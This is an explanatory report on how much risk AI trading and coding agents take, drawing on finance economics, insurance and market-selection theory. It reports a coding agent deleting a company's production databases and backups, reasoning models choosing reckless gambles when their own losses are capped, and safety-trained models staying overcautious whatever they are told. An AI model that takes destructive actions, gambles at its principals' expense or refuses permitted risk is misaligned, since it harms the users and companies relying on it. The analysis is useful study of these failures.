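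Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled fund managers from imitators. Postponing bonuses or clawing them back after a loss does not solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy. An investor who could see Oz's positions could work out before any loss that a sharp rise in the market would wipe out nearly the whole fund. In *The Not-So-Real-McCoy* (2008), Foster and Young call far greater transparency the only solution. In their 2007 paper, they are less confident that transparency would be enough, because managers can use derivatives to get around measures of risk, and some schemes would be hard to detect even in a detailed audit.

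Makarov and Plantin are more optimistic about contracts. They propose a long-term contract in which the manager's payment dates depend on her cumulative performance. It works because investors eventually learn whether she has skill, however much she gambles in the meantime. Such a contract would be hard to apply to a language model that its developer replaces within a year.

Customers can also restrict what a manager may trade. Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter (2010), in *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, find such restrictions essential because a manager can otherwise use trades to undo the incentives in a performance fee. Interactive Brokers' ban on short selling by agents that trade without approval is one such restriction, but it does not prevent every hidden risk.

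### When someone else bears the loss

A buyer who understands the risk may still choose a reckless agent if the losses fall on other people. Suppose a company with $1 million in assets can deploy an agent that raises its profit by $100,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage to others. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, twice the added profit. But the company can lose at most its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, and it comes out $90,000 ahead on average.

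Retail trading agents can do less harm to outsiders, because an account without borrowing usually can't lose more than the money in it. In retail trading, the main conflict is between the customer, who bears the trading losses, and the developer, who does not. Coding agents can do damage far beyond what their users pay for them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. The most recent surviving copy was three months old.

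Limited liability can also change what an agent itself chooses. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent with a budget that grows with its gains and shrinks with its losses. If the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop. An agent with a budget of b can lose at most b, so it treats a reward of R as max(−b, R). It chooses the action that maximizes this capped reward plus the rewards it can expect later if it survives. The cap on losses encourages gambling, but the agent also has a reason to be cautious because it would lose those later rewards if its budget ran out.

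How an agent weighs reward against survival depends on its budget and the time left. An agent with a large budget picks the action with the highest expected reward, as if its budget could never run out. An agent with a small budget tends to protect its survival if it has many rounds left and to gamble if it has few.

In one of their examples, the agent starts with $1. Each round it can flip a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gold coin is worse on average because its expected payoff is zero. But an agent with $1 can lose only $1, so a single gold flip is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = $4.50 to the agent. With three rounds to play, flipping gold first gives expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for flipping silver first. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better, because losing the first round would forfeit the other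 nine. Someone who employed the agent and had to pay the remaining $9 of a loss would want silver in both games, but the agent would still flip gold in the short one.

Ornia and colleagues gave both versions of this game to five language models. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to limit their reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose silver in both games. The researchers presented this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The instructions told the models to maximize expected returns and said that play would stop when the money ran out. The test therefore measured whether the models could find the advantage of limited liability, and it is weak evidence of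 how much risk they take without such instructions.

A heavier penalty for the bad outcome does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, a chat assistant has a user who will leave when their patience runs out. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of earning 10 points of satisfaction and a 10% chance of losing 20. A highly detailed answer has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better on average, by 7 points to 4.5. But if the user has only 10 points of patience left and one answer remains, the assistant can lose at most 10. The detailed answer is then worth more to the assistant, by 9 points to 8, and raising the possible loss from 100 to 1,000 would not change its choice. Rewarding a safe alternative can work if its possible outcomes do not overlap with those of the risky action. Giving the agent a longer horizon can also help.

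Competition could create these conditions, for instance if customers try new agents for a month and drop any that lose money early. But the model describes agents that try to maximize their own capped reward. A language model trading in someone's account would do this only if its training or instructions led it to. Training might have this effect if the developer used simulated markets where each run ended once the account was empty.

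### Bold users and the pool that insurers face

Users may also know things that sellers don't. A user who wants to gamble, or who overrates their own judgment, is more likely to pick a risk-taking agent and give it wide permissions. Anyone who offers the same terms to all users then takes on more risk than the average user would bring.

Akerlof's example was health insurance for people over 65. When an insurer raises its price, healthy people drop out first, so the remaining customers cost more to insure on average, and there may be no price at which the insurer can break even. The same could happen with insurance for AI agents. Suppose half of an insurer's customers run cautious agents that cause $2,000 of losses a year on average, and half run bold ones that cause $10,000. A premium of $6,000 would cover the average loss. But if the cautious customers will pay no more than $3,000, they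 leave, and the insurer must charge $10,000 to cover the rest. Cautious customers must then go without insurance or pay for other people's risks.

This sorting can also work in the opposite direction. A user who thinks the agent cannot fail may not insure it, while a worried user buys insurance and also supervises the agent closely. The insured agents would then be safer than average.

A simulated prediction market, in which traders bet on whether an event will happen, gives a small example of self-selection among agents. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) built traders from GPT-5.2 and instructed each to have a set level of risk tolerance. In pilot runs, traders with low risk tolerance seldom took part and put most or all of their money in investments outside the market. Maresca removed them and ran the experiment with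 five traders of medium risk tolerance and five of high. The cautious agents had stayed out by choice, not because they had lost money or customers, so the active traders in the pilot runs were more risk-tolerant as a group than the full set Maresca had created.

### Insurance for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to withdraw from AI risks. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The report says insurers are withdrawing partly because they cannot check which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. Specialist policies are available, but they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

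Many older policies still cover AI losses without mentioning them, so insurers collect no extra premium for the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says this coverage makes up most of insurers' exposure to AI losses. It also cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Several of the report's writers work for companies that sell or arrange insurance, including its lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), so they have an interest in a larger market.

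The exclusions fit Akerlof's account but do not prove it, because insurers also lack data on past losses and worry that one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. None of this evidence shows that users with riskier agents buy more insurance than others.

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) simulated customers who used the same agent product for different work, to estimate how much cautious users might overpay if insurers could not tell customers apart. With one price for everyone, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some who used agents for financial operations underpaid by up to $55,000. The researchers then based premiums on each customer's circumstances and a log of the agent's actions, which cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. They had used their own rules to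 calculate the "true" losses from the same kinds of information, so the test shows what logs could achieve if those rules were right.

Their results were more modest in tests on real coding agents. A risk score calculated from logs of 5,000 coding runs had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it ranked a dangerous run above a harmless one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Logs were more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. The researchers estimated from 1,000 real coding logs that using the score to trigger a review or other safeguard before risky actions would reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

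### Which remedies work for rare losses

A clean track record is weak evidence against a rare loss. An agent taking the 4% bet has a 5% chance of going 76 years without a loss, so a customer would need a very long record to rule the bet out with much confidence. AI agents could build such a record quickly, because a thousand copies of the same agent, each taking independent bets, accumulate 76 years of experience in four weeks. But if all thousand take the same bet on the same day, a customer learns little more from their combined record than from the record of one.

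Reputation gives a seller a reason to avoid failures it can foresee. Akerlof noted that customers can punish a brand by not buying from it again. This works best for a developer with many other products to protect. It does little to restrain a seller who can close after a crash and return under a new name, as Foster and Young suggest their hypothetical fund manager, Oz, might.

A warranty moves the loss to the seller, but it is worth only as much as the seller can pay. A developer with $5 million cannot credibly guarantee $100 million of customers' money. A large insurer can, and the reinsurer Munich Re has offered such a guarantee since 2018. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Munich Re's policy pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level or if its outputs are discriminatory. Such a guarantee covers failures that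 the parties can define and measure in advance. The insurer also has to inspect the model, or it will attract the developers whose models have the worst hidden flaws.

Audits can reveal a rare loss if the auditor can recreate the conditions that cause it. An auditor can put copies of an agent through a thousand simulated market crashes, which nobody can do with a human manager. The result is useful only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test and the developer does not change it afterwards. AIUC, which launched in July 2025 with $15 million in funding according to Fortune (2025), combines audits, certification and insurance. If it bears part of the loss when a certified agent fails, it has a financial reason to audit carefully. Trout and colleagues recommend regular retesting because the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. CSIS proposes that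 governments license independent organizations to check companies' claims about their safeguards.

Open trading logs work best when the risk is already in an agent's positions. A log of Oz's option contracts shows the possible loss before it happens, while a log of returns alone shows nothing unusual until the crash. Publishing every trade would let rivals copy a good strategy, so a developer might prefer to show the log only to an auditor. A coding agent's log can show that the agent has permission to delete a database and its backups, but not whether it will delete them.

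## The case that markets ruin the reckless

An agent's losses reduce the money it manages even if no customer or regulator sees how much risk it takes. If those losses are large and frequent enough, reckless agents will end up with little of the market's money.

### Profit and luck

Economists first made this argument about firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) pointed out that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whether or not they understand their costs or pursue a sensible goal. He compared them to thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road.

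Milton Friedman put the argument more strongly in 1953. In a passage quoted in Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), he wrote that a business that behaves as if it were maximizing its returns prospers and can expand, while one that does not can keep going only with outside resources. Blume and Easley say that economists often wrongly credit Friedman with the version about traders, and that Fama and Cootner drew out that version's implications for asset markets in the 1960s. Cootner argued that traders who forecast prices better than others accumulate wealth, so their forecasts gain influence and bring prices closer to true values.

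Alchian wrote that the more uncertain the world, the greater the chance that profits go to the "venturesome and lucky", so he did not expect the survivors to be careful. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. In each of those pairs, the winner of the first toss would have stayed ahead by luck alone.

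An agent may therefore survive for years without skill or a sensible attitude to risk. The market can reliably ruin reckless agents only if they lose money for some reason other than bad luck, and compounding is one such reason.

### How exposure affects long-run growth

Suppose an account gains 20% one year and loses 20% the next. Its average return is zero, but $1,000 grows to $1,200 and then falls to $960. With twice the exposure, the account gains 40% and loses 40%, which leaves $840. Doubling the exposure quadruples the loss, from 4% to 16%.

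The same thing happens with any exposure f, given as a multiple of the agent's capital. If an asset returns r more than the safe rate over a short period, the account's money grows by a factor of 1 + fr relative to cash. The logarithm of that factor is approximately fr − ½f²r². Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so the account's long-run growth rate is the average of these terms. If the asset's average excess return is μ and its volatility is σ, the growth rate above the safe rate is

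g(f) = fμ − ½f²σ²

The gain from exposure rises in proportion to f, but the loss from volatility rises with f². Growth is fastest at f = μ/σ², where a small increase in exposure would add equal gain and loss. This is the Kelly fraction, named after John Kelly, who studied repeated betting in 1956. A benchmark called KellyBench now tests how language-model agents size their bets.

An asset with an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20% has a Kelly fraction of 0.05/0.04 = 1.25. The dollar figures below assume that cash earns nothing and that each agent adjusts its position continuously to keep its exposure constant.

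| Exposure | Growth per year above cash | Median value of $1,000 after 20 years | Average value after 20 years | Chance of beating cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | $1,490 | $1,650 | 81% |
| 1.25 | 3.1% | $1,870 | $3,490 | 71% |
| 2 | 2% | $1,490 | $7,390 | 59% |
| 2.5 | 0% | $1,000 | $12,180 | 50% |
| 4 | −12% | $91 | $54,600 | 25% |

Agents with an exposure of 4 have the highest average wealth because a few lucky ones become extremely rich, but half of the agents at this exposure have less than $91 left.

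With compounding, taking too little risk also slows growth. Growth falls short of its peak by ½σ²(f − 1.25)², so exposures equally far above and below the Kelly fraction of 1.25 reduce it equally. An agent with an exposure of 0.5 therefore grows as fast as one with an exposure of 2, which takes four times as much risk. The shortfall from taking too little risk is limited because an agent that holds only cash still earns the safe rate, while the shortfall from taking too much has no limit.

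This argument holds only if each loss shrinks the stake for the next bet. An agent that books a $300 flight every month and occasionally books the wrong one loses about the same sum each time. These losses add up without compounding, so the volatility of the agent's results doesn't add to what its user loses in the long run.

### Which traders end up with the money

The growth formula takes returns as given, but traders change prices when they buy and sell. Blume and Easley (1992) asked who ends up with the money when prices respond. According to *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), they found that if all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who follow Kelly's rule and maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything.

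A numerical version of an example in Blume and Easley's 2008 survey shows how betting moves money between traders. Two traders start with $100 each and bet daily on an event that has a 60% chance of happening each day. One knows the true chance, while the other, an optimist, believes it is 80%. Both follow Kelly's rule, splitting all their money between the two outcomes according to their beliefs. On the first day, the accurate trader bets $60 on the event and $40 against it, while the optimist bets $80 on it and $20 against it. They then divide the $200 in proportion to what each bet on the actual outcome.

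If the event happens, the accurate trader ends the day with $86 and the optimist with $114. If it doesn't, the accurate trader has $133 and the optimist $67. The optimist wins more often, but its losses are larger than its wins. After ten days in which the event happens six times, the accurate trader has 74% of the money. The market's estimate of the chance, the average of the two beliefs weighted by money, has fallen from 70% to about 65%.

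This process can only select among the beliefs traders hold. If nobody believes 60%, the money goes to whoever is closest to it. If one trader believes 50% and the other about 69.5%, their errors are equally costly. Blume and Easley show that each will then hold nearly all the money again and again, so the market price never settles.

Accuracy is also not enough if traders bet by other rules. An accurate trader who bets far too little can fall behind a less accurate one whose bets happen to be closer to the Kelly fraction. But Sandroni found that when traders choose how much to save and are equally patient, those who predict accurately prosper and the others lose their wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to any economy where nobody could gain without someone else losing. Economies with complete markets, where people can buy a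 claim on every possible outcome, meet this condition.

In the proof, each trader buys claims that pay out in a given future outcome until the price of a claim matches the probability they give that outcome times the utility of an extra dollar in it. Everyone faces the same price, so a trader who thinks an outcome unlikely buys less spending in it, and an extra dollar there would be worth more to them. As time passes, the probability that the accurate trader gave to the actual course of events grows ever larger relative to the probability the mistaken trader gave it. The value of an extra dollar to the mistaken trader must then rise without limit compared with its value to the accurate one. If the economy's total output is bounded, this can happen only if the mistaken trader's spending falls toward zero. The shape of a trader's utility curve affects only how fast this happens.

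Blume and Easley's survey summarizes each trader's prospects in a survival index:

s = log β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience, and I measures the error in their beliefs. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market lose their wealth. For example, a trader with a β of 0.96 who believes the 60% event has a 65% chance has an index of −0.046. A trader with a β of 0.95 who knows the true chance has an index of −0.051, and so loses their wealth because the first trader's extra patience outweighs the small error.

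The index does not include risk appetite. Suppose two traders want an exposure of 4 to the asset in the table. One uses Kelly's rule but thinks the excess return is 16%, while the other knows it is 5% and minds risk much less. In the model, the mistaken trader disappears, but the bold one can survive. Prices adjust until the bold trader bears more of the economy's ups and downs, but their spending does not trend downward.

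That seems to contradict the growth formula, in which both lose 12% a year. But the bold trader in the theorem plans their spending for every possible future, at prices that respond to everyone's plans. A trading agent instructed to keep its leverage at 4 makes no such plan, and its customer decides how much money to add or withdraw, so the growth formula is a better guide to what happens to the agent.

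The theorem also requires that the economy's output neither grow without limit nor shrink toward zero. If it grows without limit, the shape of traders' utility curves matters again, and a trader with a flatter curve may take over the market even with less accurate beliefs.

### When nobody can bet against the optimist

Real markets do not offer a claim on every outcome, and Blume and Easley showed that the theorem can fail in such markets. In an example from their survey, two traders buy an asset from a third. Money put into the asset doubles each period, but one buyer always believes it will triple. Given the preferences in the example, the accurate buyer saves a quarter of their wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate buyer's grows by half each period. The accurate buyer's share of their combined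 wealth falls from 50% to 17% by the fifth period and 2.5% by the tenth.

This market offers no way to bet that the asset won't triple, so the accurate buyer can't take the optimist's money that way. The optimist wins despite the mistake by saving more.

When some markets are missing, competition doesn't always favor accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley describe a model by Beker and Chattopadhyay with only money and one risky asset, in which a patient trader with correct beliefs loses everything. Coury showed that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never approach the truth, however patient the traders are. Even when a bet is available, traders may be unwilling to make it. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models "noise traders", who act on mistaken beliefs. Because noise traders' moods are unpredictable, a mispriced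 asset may become even more mispriced, which deters better informed traders from betting against them.

AI agents work in markets with many such gaps. Interactive Brokers' ban on short selling, for example, prevents a cautious agent that trades there without approval from profiting directly from a bold agent's overpriced purchases. Outside finance there is usually nothing to trade, so a careful coding agent cannot bet that a careless one will delete a database.

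More complete markets would ruin mistaken traders more reliably, but this may not be desirable if the traders are ordinary customers. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to judge whether restrictions such as borrowing limits make people better off when their beliefs differ. A ban on borrowing protects customers from an agent's mistakes and also keeps that agent in business longer.

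### How overconfidence can pay

Even traders who badly misjudge risk may grow richer than accurate ones. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, modeled traders who misjudge how volatile returns are. If these traders are too few to affect prices, they can earn higher average returns than accurate investors with similar risk aversion. In the model, they can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one, even though they take excessive risks and spend more.

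An investor with logarithmic utility chooses the Kelly fraction, which is 1.25 here. An investor whose risk aversion is 2.5 times as high chooses an exposure of 1.25/2.5 = 0.5, and by the growth formula their wealth grows by 2% a year, which is below the maximum. If this more cautious investor believed that the asset's volatility was 12.6% when it was really 20%, they would choose an exposure of about 1.25 and their wealth would grow by 3.1% a year, because their overconfidence would cancel out their caution.

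| Volatility the trader believes in | Exposure chosen | Growth per year above cash |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 0.5 | 2% |
| 12.6% | 1.25 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 2 | 2% |
| 7.1% | 4 | −12% |

In this example, any investor who believes volatility is between 10% and 20% outgrows the accurate investor. Larger errors still lead to ruin. So if developers make most agents bet less than the Kelly fraction, selection by gains and losses will favor the somewhat bolder ones.

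Blume and Easley object that prices in De Long and colleagues' model do not respond to what traders do. They also argue that if overconfident traders came to own most of the market, their beliefs would determine prices, and accurate traders might profit by trading against them.

The other objection concerns overconfident traders as a group. De Long and colleagues argued that each one's share of wealth may eventually vanish while their combined share rises, because a lucky few become rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this can happen only with infinitely many traders. With a finite number, even the luckiest eventually fall behind.

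For agents with an exposure of 4, whether the winners make up for the others' losses depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose each agent holds a different asset, and the assets move independently. After 20 years, the luckiest one in 5,800 can expect to hold half of the group's money, so a group of a few hundred would probably contain no winner big enough to offset the losses. After 40 years, the luckiest one in about five million would hold half of the expected money. Adding thousands of accounts that run the same model and hold the same shares would not help, because they would all get rich or all be ruined together.

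### Survival and influence on prices

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) lets prices respond to trades and still finds that some mistaken traders survive. In its model, two traders each start with half of a stock that pays one dividend at the end, and neither spends any money before then. One trader knows how fast the expected dividend grows, and the other is permanently wrong about it.

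If both traders have logarithmic utility, the mistaken one loses out to the accurate one, who already holds the fastest-growing portfolio. If both are more risk-averse, moderate optimism becomes an advantage. For a risk aversion of 2 and a volatility of 20%, the formula implies that a trader who overestimates growth by less than 8 percentage points a year ends up with nearly all the wealth, while pessimists and more extreme optimists end up with almost none.

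The results also show that ignoring how prices respond can lead to wrong predictions about who survives. In the full model, optimists who are wrong by 8 to 16 points don't survive alongside accurate traders, because they hold larger positions than an analysis that took prices as given would assume. With the same numbers, that analysis would predict that they survive.

A trader who has lost nearly all their wealth can still influence prices. Kogan and colleagues illustrate this with a stock that pays a dividend between 0 and 1. When every investor has accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, the stock costs half as much as a bond that always pays 1. Kogan and colleagues then add a trader with very little money who buys most of the dividend that the stock would pay in the worst outcomes. The stock's price falls to about a quarter of the bond's, no matter how little money the trader has. The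 other investors have almost nothing to spend in those outcomes, so even a small purchase makes the remaining claims on them much more valuable. This raises the value of the bond, which still pays 1 in those outcomes.

The influence can last a long time. In one example, a pessimistic trader has almost certainly lost nearly everything by year 150 of a 400-year economy, yet the stock's Sharpe ratio is usually still near 0.45, compared with 0.15 if the pessimist had never existed. The pessimist can have this effect just by holding less stock than the accurate trader for years, without heavy borrowing.

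Agents with extreme views could therefore lose most of their money through market selection and still affect prices. Their effect would be largest on the prices of claims that pay off in a crash, which few others want to sell. No evidence yet shows that AI agents affect prices in this way.

### How long ruin takes

An agent with an exposure of 1.25 has a growth rate 15 percentage points higher than one with an exposure of 4. If both hold the same asset, the gap between the logarithms of their wealth after T years averages 0.151T, with a standard deviation of 0.55√T. The agent with an exposure of 1.25 is ahead with 95% probability when the average gap reaches 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 36 years. It takes about 480 years to be ahead of an agent with an exposure of 0.5 with the same probability, because the gap averages only 0.011T, with a standard deviation of 0.15√T.

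| Time | Chance that exposure 1.25 is ahead of 4 | Median share of their combined money with exposure 4 | Chance that exposure 1.25 is ahead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50% | – |
| 6 months | 58% | 48% | 52% |
| 1 year | 61% | 46% | 53% |
| 5 years | 73% | 32% | 57% |
| 10 years | 81% | 18% | 59% |
| 36 years | 95% | 0.4% | 67% |
| 480 years | over 99.9% | almost 0% | 95% |

The time needed to detect a poor level of exposure falls with the square of its distance from the Kelly fraction, so extreme recklessness is detected much sooner. An agent with an exposure of 12 would trail one with an exposure of 1.25 with 95% probability after about two years and four months. An exposure of 4 to an asset three times as volatile, with the same Sharpe ratio, has the same effect. Timid agents are never far from the Kelly fraction in this example, because even an exposure of zero is only 1.25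 below it. Selection therefore removes extremely reckless agents in a few years, but would need centuries to distinguish a cautious agent from one at the Kelly fraction.

Kogan and colleagues' model gives similar speeds. In one example, a trader who underestimates growth by 9 percentage points a year starts with half of all the wealth. On the most likely path, that share takes 25 years to fall to 1%.

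### Margin calls and sudden losses

The growth formula assumes that a leveraged agent sells a little whenever the price falls. An agent that holds its position can be ruined much sooner, because its lender may force it to sell.

Suppose an agent with $1,000 borrows $3,000 and buys $4,000 of the asset. Its broker issues a margin call, a demand for more money, if the agent's own capital falls below 10% of the position. If the price falls 16.7%, the position is worth $3,333 and the agent has $333 left, so the broker sells the asset unless the agent pays in more. With a volatility of 20% and an excess return of 5%, the chance of such a fall is about 31% in the first year and 59% within five years. An agent with an exposure of 1.25 would face a margin call only after a 78% fall.

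Selling a little after every fall avoids most margin calls, but it doesn't help if the price drops before the agent can react. If the price falls by 25% overnight, an agent with an exposure of four times its capital loses everything.

Margin calls remove reckless agents within months or a few years. Retail agents that cannot borrow can lose everything just as quickly by trading options. But an agent that sells insurance against crashes, like Foster and Young's fund manager Oz, may avoid ruin for many years, so markets are slowest to remove the agents whose risks are hardest to see.

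### New entrants replace the ruined

Alchian noted that how common a behavior is depends on both how often people try it and how well it survives. He expected many people to copy whatever had visibly succeeded. If new agents imitate lucky survivors, recklessness can remain common no matter how many reckless agents fail.

Suppose 20% of bold agents and 2% of cautious ones fail each year, and a new agent replaces each failure. If half of the new agents are bold, the bold share settles at about 9%. Now suppose developers instead copy the top agents in last year's rankings, 96% of which are bold, as in the earlier ranking of 100 agents without skill. The bold share then settles at 71%, even though the failure rates are the same.

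Customers' money has a similar effect. Friedman's argument allowed one exception, for a business that survives because outsiders keep supplying it with resources. An AI agent that trades for customers is always in this position. After a year of trading, the agent with an exposure of 4 would typically have lost four percentage points of market share to the one at 1.25. By Sirri and Tufano's estimates, one year near the top of the rankings could attract more than enough money to make up for that loss.

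### What ruin can do to AI agents

A model still exists after it empties a customer's account, so the ruin stops it from taking reckless risks only if customers stop using it or its developer changes it, and both depend on someone noticing the losses.

Developers also replace models too quickly for gains and losses to distinguish between them. After six months, a model with an exposure of 4 still has a 42% chance of being ahead of one with an exposure of 1.25. If its successor takes a different amount of risk, the comparison has to start again. Selection could still work on whatever stays the same across models, such as a developer's training method or a broker's limits on position size. It should work best on firms that trade with their own capital for many years, including high-frequency trading firms.

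Developers could speed up the process by simulating it. A computer can run an agent through 480 years of invented trading in far less than a day, and the developer can keep the version whose wealth grew fastest. The result will be only as good as the assumed returns. With 25 years of data on an asset with 20% volatility, the standard error of its average return is 4 percentage points. An estimated excess return of 5% is compatible with a true one from 1% to 9%, which corresponds to Kelly fractions of 0.25 to 2.25. If the true figure is 1%, an agent trained on the 5% estimate to hold a fraction of 1.25 would lose about 1.9% a year relative to cash. A developer unsure of the returns would therefore do better to train the agent to take somewhat less risk than the estimate suggests.

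Companies that use agents for other work can also fail because of them. If a coding agent has a 1% chance each month of making an error that closes the company using it, half of those companies will close within 69 months. By then, developers will probably have replaced the agent many times.

These companies' survival can also depend on their financial policies. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that aim to pay their owners as much as possible on average. Such a firm limits its reserves and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Suppose a company starts with $3 million and each year has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. It is certain to fail eventually if it pays out everything above $3 million, but it has a 70% chance of never failing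 if it keeps all its profits. Companies that keep large reserves can therefore outlast more profitable rivals and survive more mistakes by reckless agents.

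## The case that sellers choose caution

Developers and deployers set an agent's risk appetite before customers or markets can respond to it. Customers know whom to blame if an agent loses their savings, but they may never find out if it earns less than a bolder agent would have. Sellers who expect blame mainly for losses therefore have a reason to offer cautious agents, even when bolder ones would serve customers better.

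### Blame for losses and for missed gains

Suppose each customer pays a developer $50 a year and gives the developer's agent $10,000 to invest in the earlier asset, with an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%. Cash again earns nothing. Each customer loss of more than 20% in a year costs the developer an average of $500 in refunds, legal expenses and lost business.

| Exposure | Customer's average gain in a year | Chance of losing more than 20% | Developer's expected profit per customer |
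|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $253 | 0.8% | $46 |
| 1.25 | $645 | 15% | −$27 |
| 2 | $1,052 | 27% | −$86 |

An exposure of 1.25 makes the customer's money grow fastest in the long run, but the developer would choose 0.5. Attracting more customers with an agent set to 1.25 would not help the developer, who would lose money on each of them.

The result depends on how much the developer loses when customers blame it for a bad year. If each bad year cost the developer only $100, it would earn $49 per customer at an exposure of 0.5 and $35 at 1.25. It would choose the bolder agent if doing so attracted at least 43% more customers. Public rankings make this more likely, because they show customers what bolder agents earned.

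A developer's customers may also all blame it at once, leaving it with a far larger bill than a human adviser with a few dozen clients ever faces. If one model runs a million accounts that hold the same asset, there is a 15% annual chance that all the customers at an exposure of 1.25 have a bad year together. If the developer owed each of them $500, it would owe $500 million after collecting $50 million in fees.

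Who bears the losses depends on how courts and the public divide responsibility. Clatterbuck and colleagues say the user, the developer and the agent share it, and they compare agents with people who act for others. Professional bodies set standards for how lawyers must treat clients, but a personal assistant and a client settle the terms between themselves. If courts treated agents like assistants, a user who asked for risky trades would bear more of the blame, whereas treating agents like lawyers would give the developer duties that the user could not waive so easily.

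Missed gains are harder to see in work that has no published returns. A coding agent that asks permission before every command wastes a few minutes at a time, and few companies add up those minutes, whereas the deletion of PocketOS's databases made the news.

### Deciding for someone else

Sellers can also choose caution for moral reasons. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed that when we make a decision for another person, we should assume they have the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable, unless we know their attitude is different. A developer that followed this principle and knew little about its users would make its default agent cautious.

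In Buchak's own theory of risk, a gamble with two outcomes is worth the worse outcome plus a fraction r(p) of the difference between them, where p is the chance of the better one. Suppose that each dollar is worth the same to the user, and that reasonable attitudes range from r(p) = p to r(p) = p². A coin flip for $100 or nothing is then worth between $50 and $25. An agent following the principle would use the $25 figure for a stranger and take a sure $40 instead. If it knew that the user's attitude was r(p) = p, it would flip the coin.

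Clatterbuck and colleagues object that lost gains are harms too. The objection is especially strong for an agent that makes many small decisions. If it faces the same choice 100 times and always takes the $40, its user gets $4,000. Flipping the coin every time would bring in $5,000 on average, with about a 2% chance of less than $4,000. Caution that looks reasonable in each decision therefore costs the user $1,000 on average. This argument fails if the gambles all depend on the same event, such as a market crash.

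A similar dispute exists in medicine. *Position* (2025), a paper on health advice from language models, argues that overly cautious answers are themselves unethical and dangerous. It proposes that models pay more attention to context, but rejects tailoring caution to each person because users would have to give AI companies details of their mental health, finances and criminal records. Buchak's exception for known attitudes has the same drawback, since a seller can learn a user's attitude only by asking, usually with a questionnaire, or by watching what the user does.

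### How safety training changed investment choices

Developers may also make agents cautious by accident. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave a small open model from Mistral extra training on about 180 pairs of good and bad answers. The good answers were harmless, helpful or honest. For example, one declined to explain how to build a bomb. They trained a separate copy of the model on each quality and a fourth on all three.

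They then offered each copy $10 and let it bet any part of the money, with an even chance of doubling or losing the amount bet. They asked 100 times, and repeated the test after telling the model that it was a risk-loving or a risk-averse agent.

| Training | Average stake, no instruction | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | $6.98 | $6.16 | $5.52 |
| Harmless | $5.00 | $5.20 | $0.37 |
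| Helpful | $4.98 | $5.31 | $1.82 |
| Honest | $4.62 | $4.96 | $1.94 |
| All three | $1.82 | $0.99 | $0.65 |

Instructions could make the copies trained on a single quality much more cautious but not make them bold. The copy trained on all three stayed cautious whatever the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that such training creates a lasting aversion to risk that could lead to underinvestment.

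This bet cannot show underinvestment, because its average gain is zero and a risk-averse investor should stake nothing. The original model's $6.98 stake is the stranger answer. A choice between an S&P 500 index fund and a Treasury note is better evidence. Given returns since 2000, the original model put 50% in shares and the fully trained copy put in 35%. Given returns from recessions only, the original put in 43% and the copy 4%, but caution is easier to justify on those figures.

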